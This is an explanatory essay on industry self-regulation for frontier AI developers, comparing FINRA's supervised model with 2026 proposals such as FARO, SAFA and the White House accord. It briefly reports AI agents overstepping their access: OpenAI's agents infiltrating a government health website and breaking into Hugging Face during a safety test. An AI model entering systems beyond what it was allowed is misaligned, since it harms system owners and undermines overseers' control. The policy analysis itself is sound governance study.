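# Self-regulatory bodies for frontier AI developers and government enforcement

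## What is a self-regulatory body?

A self-regulatory body is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for the firms in an industry, at the industry's expense. In the United States, such bodies regulate stockbrokers, futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every American brokerage firm must join. It is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), by the legal researcher Mark Thomas, describes how Google, the chief executive of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary all backed FINRA in the summer of 2026 as the template for a body to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

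Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no agreed definition of the frontier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who wrote the paper, conceded that this definition was too imprecise to put into a regulation. Proposals for rules therefore use measurable criteria, such as a company's finances or the amount of computation used to train a model. Thomas would start with any organisation whose model took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market met in mid-2026, and would later replace this threshold with a test of capability.

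The US government's main technical office for frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI evaluates frontier models before their release, coordinates between federal agencies, helps develop standards, and assesses the capabilities of foreign adversaries' models. NIST publishes standards but does not regulate anyone. Several proposals would create an actual supervisory body with CAISI's staff at its core.

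### Four powers

A self-regulatory body in the full sense can write and interpret rules, and examine and discipline its members. Many industry groups have only one or two of these powers, and when they achieve little, it is usually because they lack the others.

A self-regulatory body's most visible power is writing rules. FINRA's rulebook includes rules on employee supervision, record-keeping and money laundering. For AI, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggests rules on minimum testing periods before release, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and publishing safety procedures.

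Interpretation gets less attention, but it matters because a general rule settles little until somebody decides what it covers. In 1989, for example, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct with over 100 management practices, including an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". The code did not specify how large the reduction had to be. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could choose to comply by redesigning its production, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices. A body with the power to interpret its own code could have ruled that office paper did not count.

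Examination means the body's own staff look at what members do. FINRA monitors brokers' operations, inspects them and investigates suspected violations. In Thomas's design for AI, examiners would follow a model at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and would also look at models a developer uses only internally. Responsible Care instead had each company rate its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form.

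Discipline is whatever the body can do to a member that breaks the rules. FINRA can fine a broker, order it to compensate customers, suspend it, or bar it from the business for good. A board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle revoke a company's membership, but it had never done so for a failure to meet the code at the time King and Lenox wrote.

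These powers depend on one another. Fines deter no one if nobody checks for breaches, and examiners can hardly find breaches if each firm decides for itself what the rules mean.

### What it is not

A trade association promotes its members' interests, which often means keeping regulators away. The chemical association traces its origins to a handful of sulphuric acid producers in 1872 and was originally meant to protect them from harmful government regulation. An association that adopts a code, as this one did, begins to resemble a self-regulatory body, but it still depends on the goodwill of the firms it would have to punish. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, in which developers coordinate on managing risk. In April 2026 every major American laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas regards the Forum as the beginnings of a regulator, but says it lacks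 statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

A technical standards-setter such as NIST writes specifications but does not enforce them. A company may follow them by choice, because its customers require it, or because another authority has made them binding.

An outside auditor checks conduct against rules that somebody else wrote. In an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six technology companies promised to use such auditors. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the accord contains no detailed technical standards for the audit, names no auditors, imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The auditor can therefore tell a company that its controls fall short of its own intentions, but has no common rules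 for judging whether those intentions were adequate.

A public agency may hold all four powers, but it gets them from the state, and its rules bind firms that never agreed to them. Australia has chosen this approach. In November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety requirements for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the thresholds and starting date are still undecided.

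Thomas grants that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the advantages of a private body, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay scales. But he points out that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator, and that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. His argument rests on how Congress has acted so far, not on private regulators being better in principle, so it is less persuasive to a reader who thinks Congress could change.

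### From voluntary to supervised

Self-regulatory bodies differ most in the authority behind their rules. At one end are voluntary bodies, which firms can join or leave freely and whose rules have no legal force of their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies would set it up themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. They still take FINRA as their model, though for now their plan has no equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA.

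The supervised body is at the other end of the range, and FINRA is the standard example. A statute requires anyone who wants to do business in the industry to join, the body's rules are binding in the way law is, and a government agency can approve, change or overturn what the body does. A broker that loses a FINRA disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

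*Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control?* (1997), an article on environmental policy, argued that most real arrangements mix self-regulation with state control, although people debate as if they had to choose between pure self-regulation and strict state control. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, shows how a mixture can work. No agency supervises the Institute, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the same plants. By the time of King and Lenox's article, the Institute had twice given the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the Commission ordered a shutdown.

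### Why rivals bind themselves, and why they cheat

A small example with invented numbers shows why competitors might ask for rules that restrict their own conduct, and why those rules then need enforcing.

In a hypothetical industry of five firms, each firm can spend 100 on a precaution that lowers its probability of an accident by one percentage point. An accident at any firm costs every firm 4,000. Each precaution therefore saves every firm an expected 40 (one per cent of 4,000) and the industry 200, twice its price. But the firm that buys it saves only 40 and so ends up 60 worse off, while its four rivals gain a total of 160 without paying anything.

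Now suppose that all five buy the precaution. Each pays 100, receives five benefits of 40, and comes out 100 ahead. But a firm that quietly drops out while the other four carry on receives 160 and pays nothing. Dropping out is better by 60 whatever the others do, so with no enforcement they all drop out and the 100 apiece is lost. Every firm has reason to vote for a rule that requires the precaution, and every firm has reason to break it. The rule holds only if a firm that skips the precaution expects a penalty above 60. (A body that catches only some offenders needs a larger fine to produce the same expectation.)

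In general, let *n* be the number of firms, *c* the price of the precaution, *d* the reduction in the probability of an accident and *L* the loss an accident causes each firm. The industry as a whole benefits from the precaution whenever *c* is less than *ndL*, but a single firm will buy it unprompted only if *c* is less than *dL*. A self-regulatory body is useful when *c* is between *dL* and *ndL*, and the expected penalty for skipping the precaution must then exceed *c* − *dL*.

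The more a firm stands to lose from an accident, the more reason it has to take precautions without a rule. A firm that would lose over 10,000 gains more than 100 from its own precaution, so it may act alone. King and Lenox make a similar point about Du Pont, which depended so heavily on the chemical industry's reputation that it had reason to join Responsible Care even if others shirked. If a firm is worth only 2,000, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, so its private gain from the precaution falls to 20 and the necessary penalty rises to 80. Thomas likewise expects AI companies to discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages.

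Competition makes the temptation stronger. A laboratory that spends longer on testing releases its model later and may lose customers, and then investors, to a rival that did not wait. Part of the 100 may therefore be business lost to competitors, and that loss disappears if everyone has to wait equally long. Thomas bases much of his case for compulsory membership on this point.

Members of a voluntary body can also resign, so an offender will pay a penalty of 61 only if membership is worth more to it than that. And even if the body enforces its rules perfectly, its members have a commercial reason to adopt only those rules that save them more than they cost. Suppose that the precaution costs 250 and that an accident also does 100,000 of damage to people outside the industry. The precaution would spare those people an expected loss of 1,000, but the five firms together would gain only 200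 from it, so they would have no commercial reason to require it. This is probably the most serious gap in pure self-regulation for AI, since the harms that worry people most would fall largely on outsiders.

### What holds such a body together, and what undoes it

The example assumed that one firm's accident hurts the other four. One standard explanation is shared reputation. Outsiders cannot see clearly into individual firms, so they judge the whole industry by its worst news. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence of this from several industries. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them. After Three Mile Island, the founding chairman of the nuclear Institute said of the plant operators that "each licensee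 is a hostage of each other licensee."

Barnett and King's study of the American chemical industry found that accidents at one firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory programme. This result is ambiguous, because a programme can reassure outsiders without making plants safer. Barnett and King acknowledge that research on several such programmes found benefits to the industry but no sign that members had curbed their harmful practices.

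The other standard explanation is that firms regulate themselves to avoid public regulation. In *Industry self-regulation*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that economists and regulatory theorists had dismissed self-regulation too early, and that it works well in some contexts. Their account includes a role for external pressure and the state, so it does not support leaving industry alone. According to a UK government review of the evidence, the threat of regulation can motivate firms to start and improve self-regulatory schemes, but monitoring without explicit threats may do more to improve results.

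Both mechanisms may already be at work in AI. Australia announced its rules for all frontier developers on the same day that it published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. The timing does not prove that the incident caused the rules, but it fits the pattern of one company's failure harming all of them.

On the standard account, self-regulation fails most often because of free riding, in which a firm, like the one in the example, skips the precaution and benefits from everyone else's. Maitland (1985), in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, found it ironic that the market, which society mainly relies on to discipline business, also prevents businesses from disciplining themselves. Free riding can also spread, since firms that would gladly comply may stop once they see others getting away with noncompliance. *Policing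 pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by the majority may depend on coercing the minority.

A subtler failure occurs when bad firms join to protect their reputations. If outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, they take membership as a sign of good conduct, so a firm with a poor record has a lot to gain from joining. After an accident, it can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compare the effect to a smoke screen and note that it works only while outsiders find it hard to judge the members for themselves. AI firms are generally hard to judge because the details of their training and safety testing are mostly trade secrets or employees' unwritten know-how.

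Some scholars believe that softer pressures can make such firms comply. A chief executive whose company lags behind may feel embarrassed in front of peers, and members may develop shared norms and learn better methods from one another. The chemical association relied on all of these pressures, holding thousands of meetings a year. King and Lenox concluded from its record that opportunism can overcome even strong pressures like these, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Compulsory membership would bring in the firms that would rather stay outside, but it would not solve the problem alone, because careless firms would remain careless until somebody examined them.

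## What has been proposed for frontier AI developers?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint organisation for frontier developers, in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to warn one another about Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting the models' answers. Such cooperation needs little enforcement, because each company wants the warnings and loses little by sharing them.

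A rule that delays a profitable release would be harder to keep. The Forum cannot take a member's model off the market, and a member that objects to a decision can leave. Thomas gives two examples of competition weakening safety measures. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee covering its new models, saying it made little sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release.

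### Turning the Forum into a regulator

In April 2026 Thomas proposed giving the Forum the powers it lacks. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join the Forum. The thresholds could be based on computing power, revenue or research spending. The agency would recognise the Forum as the industry's regulator and have the final say over its rules and penalties. Members' fees would pay for the work. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency could draw on CAISI's expertise, but Thomas would keep CAISI separate so it could continue its existing work.

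He illustrates the plan with a model that scores above a set level on the Forum's test for biological risk. The developer would have to run more tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. The outcome for the same model would be quite different under the plans that three of the companies published in June.

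### The June blueprints

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article, is the closest of the three to his design. Google suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions.

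FARO would start without technical standards of its own, so Google proposes beginning with procedural requirements. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed that framework. Before releasing a materially new model, it would also attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model appropriately. The developer in Thomas's example could therefore probably release its model if its own framework allowed it. Developers might have to submit the models themselves to outside audit, but only after FARO had adopted common standards. Walker (2026) introduced the plan for Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* and called the audits "voluntary", so FARO might at first require very little of its members.

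Google also proposes audit conditions that favour the company under review. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. Google argues that the reports could expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, which is a fair concern, but it does not say whether the supervising department could read them. Without them, the department would struggle to tell whether FARO was doing its job.

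OpenAI and Anthropic did not propose a self-regulatory body in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would instead have Congress make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response, so the model in Thomas's example could reach the public with an official warning attached.

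CAISI would also have to finish each evaluation by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The scheme's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's budget. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine frontier systems properly. If they are right, and Congress imposed the requirement too early, a developer could wait for the deadline to pass and release its model without a completed evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that most of what the scheme needs does not yet exist, and that policymakers, rather than OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

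OpenAI's plan is stronger on what happens inside a laboratory. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine two things that a check before public release would miss: powerful models that a developer used only internally, and the developer's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of further AI systems.

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, the same day as an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted a public agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of aircraft safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he argues that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, and that the agency should be able to block or withdraw those that pose unacceptable risks. The inspections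 would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

The framework itself is more tentative than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Anthropic is firm that developers should hire independent evaluators and that an agency should be able to seek fines, scaled to global revenue, from those that skip evaluations or fail to report incidents. On blocking models it offers only a range of options. In the one it describes most fully, the agency could act on any of four grounds:

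- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from models in use.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Unlike aircraft, models would not need a certificate before release. To guard against overreach, Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to seek these remedies in court and might not be allowed to rely on its own judgement of the risk. Under those limits, the agency could be unable to act against a dangerous model if both its developer and a well-qualified evaluator had underestimated the danger.

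Much would therefore depend on the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review noting any disagreements. An auditor under Google's plan would get a standard set of documents and publish nothing.

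The plans would also cover different companies. Google, like Thomas, would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and later switch to a test of capability. Anthropic's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, but it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A large company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under Anthropic's rules but not Google's, while a start-up that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations but fell below both financial limits would fall only under Google's.

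### Why companies wanted a predictable process

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within weeks, the government intervened again, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes both interventions as improvised regulation by officials who felt forced to act by fears of cyberattacks, even though the administration publicly favoured deregulation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, as its title suggests, criticises the government for lacking an established plan.

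By August, the White House had gone over a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but it declined to publish the framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. A sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, where people could question it.

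This way of regulating is awkward for a company about to release a model, because it has already spent money on training and may have promised the model to customers. It cannot tell in advance which test result would lead to a restriction, how long that restriction would last, or whether a rival with an equally capable model would be treated the same way. A published rule may still be a burden, but the company can plan for it and knows that its competitors must follow it too.

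Both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for protections of this kind. OpenAI wanted a legal deadline for evaluations, and Anthropic wanted the agency to treat equally capable models alike and developers to have quick access to a judge. They published these requests before the action of 12 June, so that action cannot have prompted them. More plausibly, the interventions widened support for later proposals.

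The most prominent of those came on 14 July from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. He called for an American standards body to test the most powerful systems before their public release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body like FINRA, with federal oversight in either case. Pre-release reviews would be voluntary at first and could later be required for market access. Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and the computing power for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). That job is more demanding than the one Google had given FARO in June, which was to start with outside auditors checking paperwork.

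A voluntary first stage would give the body time to develop its tests before anyone had to pass them, but the developers with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But Axios points out that the three laboratory heads still differed over whether government should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from the start to stop a release. Altman had called for a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies.

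### The stalled order and the turn to SAFA

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also backed the FINRA model, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a regulator in partnership with industry. According to Stan, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not corroborate each other because both rely on the same reporting by The Information.

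The three companies had begun talking to one another before the order failed. Their working group had met repeatedly since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said that he would welcome a federal framework but that the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body even without government support. In June, OpenAI had written that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. These positions are compatible if the private body is temporary, but would be hard to reconcile if it became permanent.

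According to 李, SAFA, the body that the three companies are planning, would have four functions. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and decide what the laboratories' existing safety promises require in practice. A company that has promised "appropriate" safeguards can currently decide for itself what is appropriate, much as members of Responsible Care could decide what counted as reducing waste. If SAFA made that decision instead, the companies would give up some discretion, provided that they felt bound by SAFA's answer.

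The companies have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already does some testing. Part of the working group thinks CAISI will not have the resources to test increasingly complex models and wants to add further tests.

It is also unsettled which developers would belong to SAFA. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they became capable enough, but it is hard to see how that would work without the developers' consent. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American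 laboratories of forming a "cartel". SAFA could announce that a Meta model needed evaluation, but it would have no legal means of making Meta submit it.

It is also unclear what SAFA could do to its own members, as Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Certification would give it some power over auditors, since it could presumably refuse to certify a careless one, but not over a developer that ignored a bad audit.

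The names under discussion suggest that the founders want a body that both political parties would accept. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached both. The working group considered Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, for the role of scientific adviser. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was unimpressed by the idea and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

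Little of this is official. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The Information reported the name, functions and candidates, citing anonymous sources. In late September, SAFA was still a plan.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the news about SAFA, President Trump published his accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models through internal controls during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and have an independent board committee read both sets of findings. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies already did some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord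 "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

Meta and Nvidia could sign this accord, even though their chief executives had opposed a new regulator, because it requires much less. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued all along. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord requires less than any of its signatories had publicly called for. That criticism is fair of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had asked for compulsory evaluations in June, but not of Meta or Nvidia.

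One line in the accord calls for joint action by the signatories, who "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this could be the most important part of the document if it lets rivals discuss safety without breaching antitrust law. The meetings would also give Meta and xAI, which are not among the companies planning SAFA, a place in talks about standards.

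The original text had no deadlines, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials from the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". This wording fits an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a safety test. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum internal standards for these controls and would "aim" to have held the first meeting of the board committee on compliance.

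These dates make the accord easier to check. A journalist can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but it is much harder to judge whether its minimum standards are any good. CNA mentions no penalty for a company that misses a date.

### The designs side by side

The table sets out what each plan would do. Cells are vague where the plan, or the public account of it, is vague.

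| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who punishes | What government learns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Industry body, with agency approval | Developers, using tests the body specifies | The body, or the agency if the body fails to act | Proposed rules and penalties, which it can overrule | Binding under a statute |
| OpenAI, June | Congress, with technical standards from CAISI | CAISI and certified assessors | Unspecified; CAISI could not block a release | Evaluation results and progress towards self-improvement | Binding under a statute |
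| Anthropic, June | Congress and an agency | Developers and independent evaluators | The agency, perhaps only through the courts | Serious incidents within 15 days; yearly certificates of compliance | Binding under a statute |
| Google (FARO), June | Each developer at first, later FARO | Developers; auditors check procedure | FARO, by unspecified means | Early access to models with sensitive capabilities; audit reports go to FARO | Federal oversight, but voluntary audits at first |
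| Hassabis, July | Standards body under federal oversight | The standards body | Nobody at first; later perhaps loss of market access | Depends on the form of oversight | Voluntary, possibly mandatory later |
| SAFA, September | SAFA | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA itself | No stated powers | No government oversight planned | None |
| White House accord, September | Each company, with joint meetings on standards | Internal team and outside auditor | Nobody | Progress, at meetings with officials; auditors' findings go to company boards | None |

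The plans with legal force all need Congress to act, and the only plan that the companies have begun to carry out has no legal force. Thomas proposes that a new agency recognise an existing organisation, which could turn a voluntary body into a supervised one, and Congress could treat SAFA in the same way. The accord itself says that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in time. The standards that a few companies had written for themselves could then become the starting point for rules that bind their competitors.

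## How has self-regulation under a supervisor worked in finance?

Thomas's idea of recognising an existing private body and placing an agency above it has a precedent in finance. American stock exchanges had been writing rules for their members for over a century when Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Act created the SEC but left the exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. According to an August 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, early SEC chairman William O. Douglas said that the exchanges would lead and the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" in the hope of never needing it.

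### Why a broker must belong

Much trading took place outside the exchanges, or "over the counter", where dealers traded securities directly with customers and one another. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year.

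Brokers did not have to join the NASD at first, but Congress made it expensive to stay out by letting the NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Outside firms therefore paid the public price for securities that their rivals bought for less. Joseph Hoefer, who defends the FINRA model in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), points out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act.

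In 1975 Congress gave the SEC a much larger role because, according to Cato, experience had exposed gaps between what the private bodies did and what the market needed. Congress made more of their rules and penalties subject to the SEC's approval or review, and increased the SEC's power to change their rules, write its own and enforce federal law directly. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA.

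A brokerage firm that deals with the public now has no practical alternative to joining FINRA, because no other association covers the general securities business. Its salespeople must register with FINRA too. Expulsion therefore usually puts a firm out of business, and a bar ends an individual's career as a broker.

### A disciplinary case, step by step

Suppose a brokerage adds hidden charges to the bonds it sells. On a routine visit, a FINRA examiner notices that customers paid well above the market price and refers the matter to FINRA's enforcement department. The department demands emails, trading records and testimony under Rule 8210, which obliges members and their staff to provide them. As a private body, FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can suspend or bar people who refuse.

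The National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms* describes the next stage. After the investigation, the department reviews whether it has enough evidence. If it thinks formal discipline is warranted, it tells the firm the proposed charges and the main evidence in a "Wells call". The firm then has 30 days to respond in writing.

Most cases settle without a hearing. If this firm refuses to settle, the department files a complaint and a three-person panel hears evidence from both sides. A FINRA hearing officer, who is a lawyer, chairs the panel, and the other two members usually come from the industry. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes people from inside and outside the industry.

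If the firm loses there, it can go to the SEC, which reviews the record independently. The SEC can cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it, so if it considers FINRA too lenient, it has to bring its own case. The firm's last resort is a federal court of appeals.

This process can take many years. In 2006 John Saad, a manager at a brokerage, claimed a little over $1,100 in expenses for a business trip he had not taken. FINRA barred him for life and the SEC agreed, but the court of appeals sent the case back twice before upholding the bar in 2020. An AI developer would probably replace a model before a dispute over it was resolved, even if the dispute lasted only a tenth as long.

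FINRA's fines and restitution orders are small for the industry as a whole. According to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, FINRA imposed $95.1 million in fines in 2015 and ordered over $96 million in restitution. It then regulated nearly 4,000 firms, so the fines averaged about $24,000 per firm. FINRA's statistics show that it expelled about 30 firms that year, barred about 500 people and suspended more than 700. In 2020 it expelled only a handful of firms and barred about 250 people. The drop could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA had become more lenient.

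### The Nasdaq quotes

Counts of penalties also leave out breaches that a regulator never pursues. The NASD owned the Nasdaq electronic stock market and regulated the dealers who traded there, and in the early 1990s it failed to pursue a very large breach.

A Nasdaq dealer quoted one price at which it would buy a stock and a higher price at which it would sell. The dealer earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents. But if every dealer avoided the odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞), all quotes fell on quarters and the spread could never be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose $250 with a 25-cent spread, compared with $125 with a 12.5-cent spread.

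*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by William Christie and Paul Schultz, compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991 with similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes in odd eighths of a dollar were common on the exchanges but almost completely absent for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the difference, so Christie and Schultz raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding, though they could not prove it from the quotes alone.

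Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie and Schultz showed in a second paper, written with Jeffrey Harris, that dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that spreads in those stocks fell by almost half. That timing is hard to explain innocently, since the dealers' costs can hardly have halved overnight.

The SEC began investigating after the finding became public and issued its report in August 1996. It concluded that dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and had pressured colleagues who broke it. The NASD had seen signs of the convention years earlier but had not investigated them properly. It had also been lax in enforcing its rules that dealers honour their quotes and report trades on time, and the dealers had too much influence over how it was run.

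The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The NASD also separated its regulatory staff from the business of running Nasdaq and gave people from outside the industry more seats on its boards. New SEC rules in 1997 required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own. The change to the boards may not last, because FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry hold a majority again, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a November blog post from Bureaucracy Times.

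This episode weakens one of Thomas's arguments. Thomas expects members of an AI body to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so somebody will always gain from its enforcement. The Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, but they all benefited from wide spreads, so none had much reason to complain. AI developers might be in the same position with a rule that delayed everybody's releases. If they all broke it in the same way, none would lose business to a rival that cheated, and the body might not receive a complaint for a long time.

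### Madoff and Stanford

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff's investment business collapsed and proved to be a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid old investors with new investors' money. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a multibillion-dollar fraud. FINRA had regulated both men's brokerages for years. Its board appointed a special committee to find out what its examiners had missed, and the committee reported in September 2009.

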